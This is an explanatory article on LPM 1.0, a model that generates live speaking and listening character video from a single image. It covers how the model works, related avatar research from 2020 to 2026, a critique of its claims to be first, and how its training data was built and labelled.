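# LPM 1.0, a model that generates live video of a speaking, listening or singing character from one image

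## What LPM 1.0 does and how a model generates video

LPM 1.0, short for Large Performance Model, is an AI model that turns a picture of a character into live video in which the character speaks, listens or sings. Anuttacon, the AI company of Cai Haoyu, co-founder of the Chinese game studio miHoYo, introduced it in a technical report dated 9 April 2026. By 15 April, The Decoder had covered it in an article titled *New AI model generates 45-minute lip-synced video from one photo*.

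The model needs at least one photo of the character, and its developers also designed it to accept more pictures of the same character. *LPM-1.0*, a machine-written summary of the project's web page, lists demonstrations of two-way conversation that run from 22 to 45 minutes. These demonstrations are evidence that the model can run for 45 minutes, but not that it will do so for every character and every conversation.

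A person talking to an LPM character would see it look back at them from a screen and nod, shift its gaze or change expression as they speak. When the character answers, its lips match the voice, and its head and hands move with the speech. During pauses, it keeps making small idle movements. The character can be a photographic human, an anime drawing or a 3D game character, and The Decoder reports that none of these styles requires extra training. The developers intend the model for conversational assistants, live-streaming hosts and computer-controlled game characters.

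The developers use "performance" in the model's name to mean the way a character's looks, voice and timing express intent, emotion and personality. They think earlier video models struggled to combine expressive acting, real-time speed and a consistent appearance over a long session, a conflict they call the "performance trilemma".

### Inputs, output and three states

The model takes pictures, sound and text together.

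| Input | What it contains | What it mainly steers |
|---|---|---|
| Main image | One picture of the character | Appearance and setting |
| Reference images (optional) | The same character from other angles and with other expressions | Details that the main image hides, such as teeth or a profile |
| Speak audio | The character's own voice | Lips, expression and gestures in time with the speech |
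| Listen audio | The other person's voice | Nods, glances and other reactions |
| Text | Written directions | Movement, expression and mood |

LPM 1.0 outputs a stream of pictures at 24 frames per second. The developers tested the live version at 480p (pictures 480 lines high) and a slower offline version at 720p as well.

The character is in a listening, speaking or silent state, depending on the incoming audio. When it listens, the other person's voice drives its reactions. When it speaks or sings, its own voice drives its lips and body. When neither party is talking, text directions guide its idle movements, such as glancing out of a window.

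In real conversation, people murmur "mm-hm" while someone else is still talking, so LPM 1.0 can take in both voices at once. Engineers call a system full-duplex if it can send and receive signals at the same time, like a telephone but unlike a walkie-talkie.

### From a question to a spoken reply

LPM 1.0 generates only the video, while a separate voice system supplies the words and sound. According to The Decoder, the voice models of ChatGPT and of Doubao, the assistant made by the Chinese company ByteDance, can plug in directly. The voice system can be a single model that takes in speech and produces speech, or a chain of three programs in which a speech recogniser transcribes what the user said, a language model writes an answer and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud.

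Suppose a user asks a character, "Should I take the job in Lisbon?" Before the question, video of the character idling is already running. When the user begins to talk, the software sends the microphone signal to the voice system, which uses it to work out an answer, and to LPM 1.0, which receives it as listen audio. After a short delay, while the user is still asking the question, the character turns attentive and perhaps tilts its head.

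The voice system then produces a reply: "It depends on what you would be leaving behind." The sound arrives in pieces, and the software passes each piece to LPM 1.0 as speak audio. The model generates matching lips, expression and gestures, and the software aligns the voice and video on one timeline so the user receives them together. After the last word, the character returns to idling. If the user interrupts, the voice system stops the reply and the video model returns to the listening state.

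So the timing of a turn depends largely on the voice system. If it mistakes a pause for the end of the question, the character starts moving its lips too early, however good the video is. According to *One Model Talks Another One Thinks*, an article about OpenAI's GPT-Live voice model from the education company DeepLearning.AI, developers spent years tuning silence thresholds and guessing whether a speaker had finished or was only thinking. A full-duplex voice model instead continually chooses whether to speak, wait or murmur. ByteDance has put such a model into the Doubao app, and ByteDance Seed's *Introducing Seed Full Duplex Speech LLM* reports 40% fewer premature responses than with half-duplex models, which take turns like walkie-talkies.

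The split can also make a character's reactions contradict its reply. LPM 1.0 generates the listening reactions from the user's voice while the voice system is still working out the reply, and nothing in the basic arrangement makes the two agree. A character could nod warmly through a proposal and then advise against it. Text directions can reduce the mismatch, but only if another program writes them in time. The developers suggest that a single model may one day replace the separate parts and determine both what a character says and how it behaves while saying it.

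### Making video out of noise

To a computer, video is a long list of numbers. One second of video with 24 frames, 832 by 480 pixels per frame and three colour values per pixel contains 832 × 480 × 3 × 24 numbers, or about 29 million. Generating them all directly would be very slow, so most current video models, including LPM 1.0, work on a compressed form called the latent. An encoder network compresses video into latents, and a decoder network turns latents back into pixels.

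A typical encoder might shrink width and height eightfold, merge every four frames into one and store 16 numbers at each remaining position. The same second of video then takes 104 × 60 × 6 × 16, or roughly 600,000 numbers, 1/48 of the original. Much of what the encoder drops is redundant. For example, a wall behind the character hardly changes from one frame to the next. Fine detail is more easily lost, and the decoder has to restore it.

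The model generates a latent by starting from random numbers and removing noise from them step by step. It learns to do this from real video. During training, engineers encode a clip, mix random noise into it and have the network estimate how to get back to the clean clip. In flow matching, the variant of the method that Anuttacon's developers used, the usual recipe for the mixture is a straight line:

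z = (1 − t) × x + t × n

Here x is a clean value, n is a noise value and t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture z and t, and learns to estimate n − x, the direction from clean to noisy. For example, if x = 0.8 and n = −0.4, then at t = 0.5 the mixture is 0.2 and the direction is −1.2. Going back to t = 0 means subtracting 0.5 × (−1.2) from 0.2, which gives 0.8, the clean value.

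That sum is exact because x was known from the start. When the model generates something new, it has no clean clip, only the network's estimate. Pure noise is compatible with many clips, and the best single guess is roughly their average, a blurred face with its mouth neither open nor shut. The model therefore takes a small step in the estimated direction, makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner result, and repeats this, often for dozens of steps. Early steps determine the broad layout and later ones the detail. Each step requires a full pass through the network, which in LPM 1.0 has 17 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the number of steps largely determines how long a clip takes to generate.

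The network that does this is a diffusion transformer. It cuts the latent into small patches, called tokens, and relates them to one another through attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the token's query against every token's key, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the tokens' values. For a token at the left corner of the mouth, 70% of the weight might go to the same corner a moment earlier, 20% to the right corner and 10% to the cheek. This keeps the two halves of a smile rising together and a mole in the same place from one frame to the next.

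Attention takes a lot of computation because it compares every token with every other. The developers note that high-resolution video often has more than 50,000 tokens, so the network makes at least 2.5 billion comparisons each time it applies attention across the whole clip. A clip twice as long has twice as many tokens and therefore needs four times as many comparisons.

Conditioning ties the video to a particular character and sentence by giving the network further inputs that steer what it generates. The network trains on clips together with their sound and written descriptions, so it learns which mouth shapes go with which sounds. For example, lips close at the start of "ma" and round for "oh". With the same starting noise and picture, swapping one syllable for the other should change the character's mouth but not the shirt. Sound and text also reach the video through attention, this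 time comparing the video tokens' queries with keys computed from the sound or text.

Conditioning narrows the range of possible results but still leaves more than one. The syllable "ma" doesn't determine what the eyebrows do, though a written direction such as "hesitates, then smiles" may. The model fills in any detail the inputs don't determine with something plausible from its training, which is harmless for the way a sleeve falls but less so for the shape of someone's teeth.

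### Whole clips, live video and the one-second budget

Anuttacon built two versions of the model. Base LPM, the offline version, processes a whole clip at once, so its attention can draw on both earlier and later parts of the clip. If the soundtrack has a laugh in its fourth second, for example, Base LPM can start a smile in the third. This suits existing recordings, and Ailing Zeng, the project manager, mentioned podcasts and film dialogue to The Decoder as uses.

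Online LPM, the faster version that the developers trained to imitate Base LPM, generates video during a live conversation, so it can use only past and present input. It makes the video in one-second chunks, each continuing from the ones before it. A person listening to a sad story often changes expression just before the end, because they can guess what is coming. A live model can do something similar only if it has learned from many conversations what tends to come next.

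A second difficulty is that Online LPM builds each new chunk of video on its own earlier output, including any flaws. If one chunk makes the skin slightly too dark, the next chunk starts from the darker skin and may darken it again. This gradual change of face, colour or shape is called drift, and it makes a long live video much harder to generate than a series of short clips.

A live character also has to be generated fast enough to keep up with the conversation. *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction* (2026), from Runway, a video company that sells its own live characters, defines real-time generation as making video frame by frame, live, in response to the user, instead of delivering a finished clip. In practice, such systems usually make several frames together. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技) published timings for Runway's system in *Runway突破实时视频生成瓶颈* (2026).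 The system shows 24 frames per second and generates four at a time, so each group has to be ready in 166.7 milliseconds. In a first test on four H100 chips, Nvidia processors common in AI data centres, each group took 240.9 milliseconds. At that rate, a minute of conversation takes about 87 seconds to generate, and the picture falls further behind the longer the conversation lasts. Runway's engineers eventually reduced the time to 147.4 milliseconds, which is under the limit.

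Online LPM must generate each second of video in less than one second. A model that takes 0.9 seconds can keep up indefinitely, while one that takes 1.1 seconds is six seconds late after a minute of video.

Conversation requires the character to react quickly, as well as video that is generated as fast as it plays. A system that took ten seconds to produce its first frame and then ran at full speed would never fall further behind, but it would be too slow to talk to. Chunk length limits how short the delay can be, because Online LPM finishes each chunk with the inputs it started with, and new sound takes effect only in a later chunk. If a user interrupts just after a chunk has begun, the character carries on as before for most of a second. Shorter chunks would shorten that delay. Generating well ahead of playback would protect against stutter but lengthen the delay, because the video already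 in the queue was generated before the interruption.

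## From lip-syncing to live avatars, 2020 to early 2026

By 2020, some models could convincingly animate a mouth from recorded speech, but only for one person, after training on hours of that person's footage. Others worked for any face and any voice, but only on a still picture. In ordinary video, where heads turn and the light changes, the lips fell out of sync with the sound. Viewers can notice a mismatch that lasts only 0.05 to 0.1 seconds.

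### From the mouth to the whole face

Prajwal, Namboodiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need*, traced poor lip-syncing to the models' training. The models learned mainly by reproducing real frames pixel by pixel. The lips account for less than 4% of the reproduction error, so a model could do well even with the wrong mouth shape. An earlier system, LipGAN, added a second network to check whether the lips matched the sound, but that network was right only about 56% of the time.

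The team's own system, Wav2Lip, used a checker already trained on real video. It compared five frames at a time with the sound and was right about 91% of the time on whether they matched. The team then stopped training the checker, because one that keeps learning from imperfect generated faces starts to react to their visual defects instead of to mistimed lips. In the team's tests, people preferred Wav2Lip's videos to those of earlier methods more than 90% of the time.

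Wav2Lip repainted only the region around the mouth and kept the head movements, eyes and rest of the expression from existing footage. It could dub a lecture into another language, but it could not add head movement to a photograph. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, lists some of the systems that animated more than the mouth. SadTalker predicted expressions and head poses for a 3D model of the face. EMO and Hallo used diffusion to generate a moving portrait directly from sound, and VLOGGER added the upper body and hands.

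Diffusion made these portraits more expressive but also slow to generate. VASA-1, which Microsoft Research Asia introduced in April 2024, avoided most of that delay by using diffusion to generate only the motion, not the pictures. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) first trained a network to split a picture of a face into four parts: its 3D appearance, its identity, the pose of the head, and a code for "facial dynamics", which covers the lips, gaze, blinking and all other facial movement. To keep pose and expression separate, they took two frames of the same person, gave the second frame the head pose of the first, and gave the first frame the expression of the second. The two results should match, so they penalised any difference.

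A diffusion transformer then generated a sequence of poses and expressions from the voice, and a decoder combined these with the appearance from the original photo. The transformer has about 29 million parameters, roughly one six-hundredth of LPM 1.0's 17 billion. On a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090, VASA-1 streamed 512-by-512-pixel video at up to 40 frames per second after a 170-millisecond delay. Xin Tong, who advised the VASA-1 team, is probably the same Xin Tong listed as one of two project leads in LPM 1.0's technical report.

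On one set of clips, VASA-1 scored higher for lip-syncing than real video did (8.84 against 7.64), so a high lip-sync score is weak evidence that a face looks natural. Based on the paper's measurements, the generated heads in those clips moved only about 60% as much as the real ones. VASA-1 handled people only down to the torso and did not model hair or clothing that moves on its own.

### Large video models bring richer movement

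To show a whole person moving through a scene, a model has to generate the whole picture. By 2025, developers could start with large video models already trained on all kinds of footage and teach them to follow a voice. Suitable training material was hard to find. A voice is closely related to the face but hardly at all to the camera, the lighting or most of what the body does. Developers therefore discarded clips that did not show a clear, well-synchronised speaker, which also removed much of the interesting movement.

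For ByteDance's *OmniHuman-1*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (February 2025) had 18,700 hours of video of people, but only 13% passed their checks for lip-syncing and visible poses. They used the rest to teach the model to generate motion from a picture and a text description, which does not require lips that match the sound. The clips that passed taught it to follow sound and skeleton-like drawings of poses. The researchers trained with poses least often, because a model given the exact position of every limb can rely on that instead of learning from the voice. The model could generate gestures, full bodies, singing and people handling objects.

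Its successor, *OmniHuman-1.5* (Jiang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), addressed earlier models' tendency to produce simple, repetitive gestures that followed the rhythm of the voice but not its meaning. It added two language models that plan the acting. The first works out the character's personality, emotion and intent from the picture and the soundtrack, and the second writes a schedule of expressions and actions. When the researchers removed the planning, their measure of hand movement fell from 169 to 122. In scenes with several people, viewers marked motion as unnatural at a rate of 0.12 with planning and 0.63 without it.

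OmniHuman-1.5 usually made five-second clips of 120 frames, and could start a clip from the last frames of the previous one. When the model was given a recorded dialogue, its characters switched between speaking and idling at the right moments. Its developers mentioned live conversation only as a possible use if others could make the model faster.

KlingAvatar 2.0, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, focused on making longer videos. *KlingAvatar 2.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that first generates a rough, low-resolution version of the entire video. It then sharpens selected frames and fills the gap between each pair with a short clip that must start and end on those frames. The fixed frames leave errors little time to build up and let the system generate several clips at once. The developers report a consistent appearance in videos of up to five minutes.

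KlingAvatar 2.0 was tested with Good/Same/Bad comparisons, in which raters see two videos made from the same input and choose the better one or call them equal. The score, calculated over 300 test cases, is wins plus ties divided by losses plus ties, so a result above 1 favours KlingAvatar 2.0. It scored 1.94 against OmniHuman-1.5 and 1.26 against the commercial service HeyGen, though HeyGen did better on lip-syncing, where KlingAvatar 2.0 scored 0.86.

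KlingAvatar 2.0's blueprint requires the full soundtrack in advance. In a live conversation, a system can't plan the character's expression ten seconds ahead, because it depends on what the user says next. OmniHuman-1.5 has a similar problem because its planning starts by analysing a finished audio clip. Both designs therefore suit offline production, and faster hardware alone would not make them work live.

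### How distribution matching distillation works

To make a large diffusion model run live, developers must first reduce the number of steps it takes. Distillation does this by training a fast model, the student, to reproduce the output of a slower and better one, the teacher. The obvious method is to give both the same random noise and train the student to match the teacher's exact result. But learning to jump straight from noise to a particular picture is hard, and the slow teacher has to run through all its steps to produce each example.

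*One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2023) relaxed the requirement that each of the student's pictures match a particular picture from the teacher. It required only that the student's pictures as a group be distributed like the teacher's, with the same kinds of picture in the same proportions.

The method compares two "scores". A score is the direction in which to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. Any denoising network supplies one, because its estimate of the clean picture gives that direction. The "real" score comes from a frozen copy of the teacher and points toward pictures the teacher would make. The "fake" score comes from a second copy, continually retrained on the student's latest output, and points toward pictures the student makes now.

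In each round of training, the student generates a picture, the software adds noise to it, and both networks estimate the clean version. Training then adjusts the student so that its picture moves in this direction:

change = real score − fake score

At a given noise level, this difference is proportional to the difference between the two estimates. Suppose one number in the picture describes how far the mouth is open. In the teacher's pictures, this number ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, but the student nearly always produces 0.3. If the added noise hides most of the picture, the frozen network estimates about 0.5 and the retrained one about 0.3. The difference of +0.2 pushes the student to produce mouths that are open wider. Once the student's pictures have the same distribution as the teacher's, the two estimates are equal and the push disappears.

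The real score alone would drive all the student's pictures toward the most probable ones, perhaps the same neutral face every time. Subtracting the fake score pushes the student away from whatever it already makes too often. The student can still lose variety, so the researchers also trained it on a modest set of finished examples from the teacher. Their student made an image in 90 milliseconds, compared with 2,590 for the teacher, the image model Stable Diffusion.

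### Generating video in order, and why it drifts

A model that has to process a whole clip at once cannot support a conversation, even if it uses very few steps. *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CausVid, which combines distribution matching with generation in order. CausVid makes video in chunks, and each chunk attends only to itself and earlier chunks. It stores the attention keys and values of earlier chunks in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

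Distribution matching suits this arrangement because it works even when the student and teacher are built differently. CausVid's teacher could use both earlier and later frames, while the student used only earlier ones. When the researchers tried a teacher also limited to earlier frames, it accumulated errors over time and the student learned the same flaw.

The teacher took 219 seconds to make a ten-second clip. CausVid used 4 steps instead of 50, produced its first frames after 1.3 seconds, and then generated 9.4 frames per second on one H100. Its video plays at 12 frames per second, so generation was still about 22% slower than real time. Quality remained good for around 30 seconds, but a 14-minute sample became slightly overexposed, and the researchers acknowledged that extremely long videos still got worse.

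The usual way of training such models makes drift likely. In a method called teacher forcing, engineers train the model to generate the next frames from real earlier ones. Those earlier frames are always correct, so the training doesn't teach it to repair flawed ones. In live use, the model continues from frames it generated itself and carries their flaws forward. After enough chunks, these frames are unlike any in its training, and its estimates become even less reliable. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

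One remedy, diffusion forcing, adds random noise to the earlier frames during training so that the model learns to cope with imperfect ones. CausVid used this method. But *Sparse Forcing* (2026) notes that the frames beneath the noise still come from real video, and that random noise doesn't closely resemble gradual errors such as a face slowly changing colour. Ideally, engineers would train on flawed earlier frames paired with their correct continuation. *Rolling Forcing* (2025) points out that no such pairs are available, because there is no footage of what should follow a particular model's mistakes.

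Distribution matching doesn't need a correct answer to compare the student's output with, because its two scores can be computed for whatever the student generates. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) uses this property. During training, the model generates a video piece by piece, building on its own earlier output, just as it will in use. According to the abstract, the training objective evaluates the entire generated sequence. An early mistake that spoils later frames therefore counts against the model, and training favours versions that recover from their mistakes. Huang and colleagues report that the method can stream video in real time on a single RTX 4090.

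Training a model on its own output reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it. *Rolling Forcing* found that errors still build up severely once a video runs past the length used in training. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026), published that November, notes that other researchers have seen colours shift and pictures blur even without the mismatch between training and use. So exposure bias explains only some of the drift. LPM 1.0's developers later used both distribution matching and training on the model's own output, along with further measures against drift.

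### The live avatars of 2025

Developers soon applied these methods to talking characters. In June 2025, *TalkingMachines* (Low and Wang, 2025) presented FaceTime-style video that a diffusion model generated in sequence from a voice. The project also connected to LiveKit, open-source software for live audio and video, so it covered delivering the call as well as generating the video.

Two systems with 14 billion parameters followed in December. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba and several Chinese universities, report that one of them, Live Avatar, generates 45 frames per second on five H100s. It stores a noisy version of the earlier video in its KV cache, which should make it rely less on fine details that may be wrong.

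The other was SoulX-LiveTalk, which its developers later renamed SoulX-FlashTalk. Shen, Qiao and colleagues (2025) kept two-way attention inside each chunk, where all the frames are available anyway, and added a mechanism for recovering from accumulated errors. They report 32 frames per second.

| System | First published | What it generates | Reported speed | Delay at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
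| VASA-1 | April 2024 | Talking head | Up to 40 frames per second on one RTX 4090 | 0.17 seconds |
| CausVid | December 2024 | General video, without sound control | 9.4 frames per second on one H100 | 1.3 seconds |
| Live Avatar | December 2025 | Talking character | 45 frames per second on five H100s | 1.21 seconds |
| SoulX-FlashTalk | December 2025 | Talking character | 32 frames per second | 0.87 seconds |

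These figures come from each system's own developers, who used different hardware and picture sizes, so they can't be used to rank the systems. They do show that large video models were fast enough for live use before LPM 1.0 appeared, though they needed a lot of computing power. Live Avatar used five data-centre chips to generate 45 frames per second, or nine per chip, while VASA-1 managed 40 on a consumer card by generating much less.

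The company JD developed a system that needs less computing power, which first appeared as JoyAvatar-Flash. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *JoyStreamer-Flash* that it generates 16 frames per second on a single chip. That is fast enough for live video at 16 frames per second, but matching LPM 1.0's 24 would require a system 50% faster. The model uses more denoising steps on the opening frames because all later frames build on them.

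Live Avatar, SoulX-FlashTalk and JoyStreamer-Flash all describe their video as infinite, meaning that generation has no built-in end. This alone does not show that a face will look the same after several hours.

Huang, Guo and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, Live Avatar was the first practical way to stream a 14-billion-parameter diffusion model in real time for avatar videos of unlimited length. Shen and colleagues call SoulX-FlashTalk the first system of that size to start in under a second. Both claims can be true because they cover different combinations of size, speed and delay.

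### Faces that listen

TalkingMachines, Live Avatar and SoulX-FlashTalk animate a character from its own voice. While the user is talking, these systems have no signal for the character to react to. They can keep the character moving, but it will nod at the right moment only by chance.

Other researchers had been working on generating listeners for several years. In 2022, Mohan Zhou and colleagues published a dataset and a first model for "responsive listening heads", and their ViCo project also produced a dataset of conversations. Listening is harder to learn than lip-syncing because the sound determines much less of how the face moves. A "b" requires closed lips, but a sad story may bring a frown, a slow nod or no movement at all. Comparing a generated listener with a recording therefore penalises many reactions that would have been natural. A model trained to minimise its average error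 may produce a face that barely moves.

Later projects moved from faces that only listen to characters that both speak and listen. They include INFP and ARIG. ARIG's developers presented it in 2025 as a way to generate interactive heads for real-time conversations. X-Streamer, from September 2025, combined sound and video in one interactive model. In January 2026, Taekyung Ki and colleagues introduced Avatar Forcing, a real-time interactive head for natural conversation. LPM 1.0 took up the same two-way exchange three months later.

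By early 2026, three kinds of systems had developed largely in parallel: large offline models that generated characters with expressive bodies, fast models that generated talking characters, and interactive models that generated heads that could also listen.

### The performance trilemma and the claim to be first

*LPM-1.0* describes a "performance trilemma", a conflict between expression, speed and stability. It says that models built for speed and stability tend to produce robotic, repetitive movement, while models built for expression are too slow to respond live. The paper cites eight systems when it introduces the trilemma, including both OmniHuman models, KlingAvatar 2.0, Live Avatar and SoulX-FlashTalk, but does not rate each of them on the three qualities at that point.

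The offline models OmniHuman-1.5 and KlingAvatar 2.0 fit the description well, since they have richer acting but need a soundtrack that already exists. VASA-1 also fits, with the opposite trade-off. It is fast, and its faces are unlikely to drift much because every frame takes its appearance from the same photo, but it doesn't generate a body, which limits the acting.

The trilemma is harder to confirm for the live systems of December 2025. Their developers report real-time speed and unlimited length at a scale close to LPM 1.0's, so by their account two of the three qualities were already available together. Whether the trilemma still held depends on how well their characters act, which speed figures don't measure. The most direct evidence is a set of comparisons that LPM 1.0's own developers ran against Live Avatar, SoulX-FlashTalk, KlingAvatar 2.0 and OmniHuman-1.5. The trilemma is best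 understood as describing the systems available at the time, since nothing in the mathematics of diffusion rules out all three qualities at once. LPM 1.0's developers themselves present the model as a workable solution.

The LPM 1.0 paper also says that earlier models lacked four things: listening behaviour, good control through several kinds of input, enough pictures to define a character, and a large video model trained specifically on people. The criticism about listening is fair for the speech-driven systems. The claims about control and training are less clear-cut, because OmniHuman-1 already combined text, sound and poses and learned from 18,700 hours of video of people, and both OmniHuman-1.5 and KlingAvatar 2.0 use written plans to direct the acting. The point about pictures makes sense, since a model given a single photo with a closed mouth has to invent the teeth.

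*LPM-1.0* also claims the first system that generates video of one character in full-duplex conversation. If this means the first live character that both listens and speaks, the claim is doubtful. ARIG, X-Streamer and Avatar Forcing all came earlier, and their developers describe all three as interactive and two explicitly as real-time. The LPM 1.0 report cites all three but leaves them out of its main comparisons. The four systems it compares there are driven by speech alone, so outperforming them is not evidence that LPM 1.0 was the first to listen as well as speak.

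The claim is easier to defend in a narrower form. ARIG and Avatar Forcing generate heads, while LPM 1.0 also generates gestures and body movement, follows written directions, accepts extra reference images and is designed for long sessions. It may well have been the first live system to combine all of this. The closest potential counterexamples are X-Streamer and FlowAct-R1, a January 2026 project on interactive video of human figures. Only a direct comparison of the three systems' capabilities would settle the question.

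## The training data: teaching a model to listen as well as speak

A video model can learn to listen only from footage of people listening, which is scarce because camera operators and editors usually stay with whoever is talking. Anuttacon's paper *LPM-1.0* estimates that about 10% of conversational segments show the listener alone. Most of the rest show the speaker, and a smaller share shows both people.

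Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Monologue* that a speaker's lips follow the sound almost instantly, while a listener's reactions depend on the meaning and tone of a longer stretch of speech and on signs that the speaker is about to finish. To learn these reactions, a model needs the other person's voice on a separate track. The team found that the two voices often overlap or run together in the large collections of conversation video that already existed.

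Those collections also lack labels for the reactions themselves. *GLARE* (Liao, Suh and colleagues, 2026) later added such labels to 147 hours of conversation, pairing one person's voice with video of the other. It marks the start and end of 64,557 reactions, or about one every eight seconds. Smiles are the most common and looks of surprise the rarest. Anuttacon's developers had to build their own dataset before *GLARE* appeared.

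### Cutting and filtering the footage

The developers started with long videos of many kinds. A large team of annotators checked the picture quality and whether the conversations were usable. Software then cut the videos into single shots, because a model trained on clips that contain cuts may learn that people can suddenly jump across a room. Another program removed shots with nobody in them or too many people.

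Human inspectors and software next looked for five groups of defects:

- **Editing:** logos, subtitles, special effects, dropped frames and skin-smoothing filters
- **Picture quality:** blur, flashing and sudden shifts in colour
- **Authenticity:** still images, AI-generated video and artificial backgrounds
- **Framing:** incomplete figures and split screens
- **Sound:** speech out of step with the picture, or moving lips with no sound at all

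A model reproduces what it trains on, so subtitles or smoothed skin in the clips could reappear in its video. In a final manual inspection, fewer than 1% of the clips still had defects. Filtering and later balancing together left less than 10% of the original material.

### Speaking, listening or idle

The developers favoured shots with several people because they show more turn-taking and shared attention. Software tracked each person and cropped a separate video around them, so a shot of two people became two single-person clips.

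A small neural network then labelled every frame of each clip based on whether the soundtrack contained speech and whether the person's lips moved in time with it.

| Speech on the soundtrack | Lips | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Moving in time with the speech | Speaking |
| Yes | Still | Listening |
| Yes | Moving out of time with the speech | Discarded |
| No | Still | Idle |
| No | Moving | Discarded |

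Suppose a six-second shot shows Ana and Ben at a table. Ana talks for four seconds while Ben nods with his mouth closed, and then both are silent for two. At 24 frames per second, Ana's clip gets 96 "speaking" frames and Ben's gets 96 "listening" frames. Each clip then gets 48 "idle" frames. If Ben had been chewing while Ana talked, his lips would have moved out of time with her voice, and the software would have discarded that stretch even though he was listening.

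The original shot has one soundtrack for both people. The software works out who is speaking at each moment by comparing the two clips' labels, ignoring brief spikes and favouring assignments that stay stable over time. It then makes two versions of the soundtrack. One suppresses any speech by the listener, which leaves Ana's sentence. The other suppresses the speaker's voice, which leaves almost nothing because Ben hasn't spoken. Both versions keep the idle stretch.

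The developers write only that each clip receives "the corresponding audio variant". The way the finished model uses sound suggests that the same recording of Ana's voice serves as speak audio in her clip and as listen audio in Ben's, where the speak audio is silent. Without Ana's voice, nothing in the sound would explain Ben's nods, and the model couldn't learn when to nod. If Ben answers, the roles swap.

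The developers count someone as listening only if their behaviour corresponds to the sound, for example if they sway to music or follow spoken instructions. Someone whose lips are closed during speech may not be listening, because the speech could be narration that the person on screen can't hear. The rules in the table can't distinguish these cases, so the developers added a second check based on the content of the whole clip.

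### How accurate the labels were

The frame labeller is adapted from LR-ASD, an existing network that detects who is speaking. The developers trained it to recognise listening and idling as well, using 20,000 clips (about 95 hours) that people had labelled frame by frame. They then tested how well it separated speaking from listening on 2,000 other clips, half from each of two types of footage they call only "Domain 1" and "Domain 2". It labelled 89.75% of frames correctly in Domain 1 and 87.63% in Domain 2.

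In Domain 2, the labeller was worse at recognising listening than speaking. Human annotators had marked 127,905 frames as listening. The labeller identified 103,669 of them correctly, a recall (the share of real cases found) of 81.05%, and labelled the other 24,236 as speaking. Its recall for speaking was 94.05%. The developers attribute the gap to background noise and speech from people outside the picture. The gap was smaller in Domain 1, where recall was 87.99% for listening and 91.62% for speaking.

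The labeller missed many of the listeners in Domain 2, but its listening labels had high precision, meaning that most of them (93.01%) were correct. Its speaking labels were less reliable, as about 16% of the frames marked as speaking showed a listener. Training on those frames without further checks would have paired closed lips with a voice labelled as the person's own, which could have weakened the model's lip-syncing.

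The F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For listening in Domain 2, this gives 2 × 0.9301 × 0.8105 / (0.9301 + 0.8105), or about 0.866, which researchers often write as 86.6. A system needs both high precision and high recall to score well. If it found only a tenth of the listeners but never made a false identification, it would have perfect precision but an F1 of about 18.

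The developers left clips with overlapping speech out of this test because the correct label would have been ambiguous. The accuracy figures therefore don't cover moments when a listener murmurs "mm-hm" over the speaker, although a full-duplex model has to handle them. The developers also don't explain how they suppress one of two voices or measure how cleanly they do it. Weng and colleagues do describe their method for VoxHear, their own 1,206-hour dataset. One network split the mixed soundtrack into a track for each person, another checked that each track still matched that person's lips, and they kept only the clips that passed.

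For the second check, Anuttacon's developers used Qwen3-Omni, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that processes video and sound together. They trained it further on 15,000 hand-labelled clips, mainly to catch speakers' pauses labelled as listening and speech unrelated to the person in the picture. They compared the retrained model with Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Category | F1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | F1, tuned Qwen3-Omni |
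|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 76.80 | 76.22 |
| Listening in a dialogue | 67.58 | 76.48 |
| Listening outside a dialogue | 64.76 | 56.77 |
| Silence | 63.96 | 83.36 |
| Speaking | 69.88 | 80.55 |
| Overall | 70.47 | 78.37 |

The tuned model improved most on silence, mistaking only 9.0% of silent clips for speaking, compared with 24.4% for Gemini. But it did worse on listening outside dialogue, such as reacting to music, so LPM 1.0's training examples of that behaviour are probably less reliable. It also mislabelled 25.4% of clips of listening in a dialogue as conversation, compared with 19.1% for Gemini.

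The overall scores presumably give more weight to the more common categories, since they differ from the simple averages of the five categories, which are 74.7 for the tuned model and 68.6 for Gemini. The tuned model leads by 7.9 points on the overall scores and by 6.1 on the simple averages. The developers tested the frame labeller and the second check separately and don't give an error rate for the labels that remained after both.

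### Making the listeners livelier

The developers ended up with about 3.5 million clips of listeners. They don't give the total length, but they trained Base LPM on clips of three to eight seconds. If the listener clips were also that long, they would total 2,900 to 7,800 hours, many times the 147 hours in GLARE.

Most of these people listened quietly. More than 70% of the labels for emotion and facial expression were neutral or "cognitive", which covers states such as concentration. Anger, fear and distress each made up less than 3%, and in about 90% of the data people barely moved. A model that reproduced these proportions would usually show a calm, nearly still face, and it would have had few examples of how someone reacts to shocking news.

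To change the balance, the developers selected about 470,000 clips, 13% of the total, in which the listener showed clear emotion or was actively engaged. They used these for fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller, chosen set. They also used neutral clips less often and clips of rare reactions more often, to balance emotion, expression, energy and movement. For example, if clips of frightened listeners made up 2% of a collection, using each of them four times as often would raise their share to about 7.5%.

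Some of the selected clips show a change of feeling, such as a listener who alternates between amusement and embarrassment. Others show a brief interruption, such as a smile that gives way to surprise and then returns. These clips give the model examples of how one expression turns into another.

The drawback is that real listeners are mostly calm, so a livelier dataset represents how people listen less accurately. Nuance Labs raises a similar concern in *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026), which introduces a competing live character. The company argues that averaging many people makes expressions muted, while training toward emotion labels makes them cartoonish. It instead worked with an actress to capture how she listens, reacts and speaks. That suits a single character with her face and voice, but LPM 1.0 has to animate any character a user supplies.

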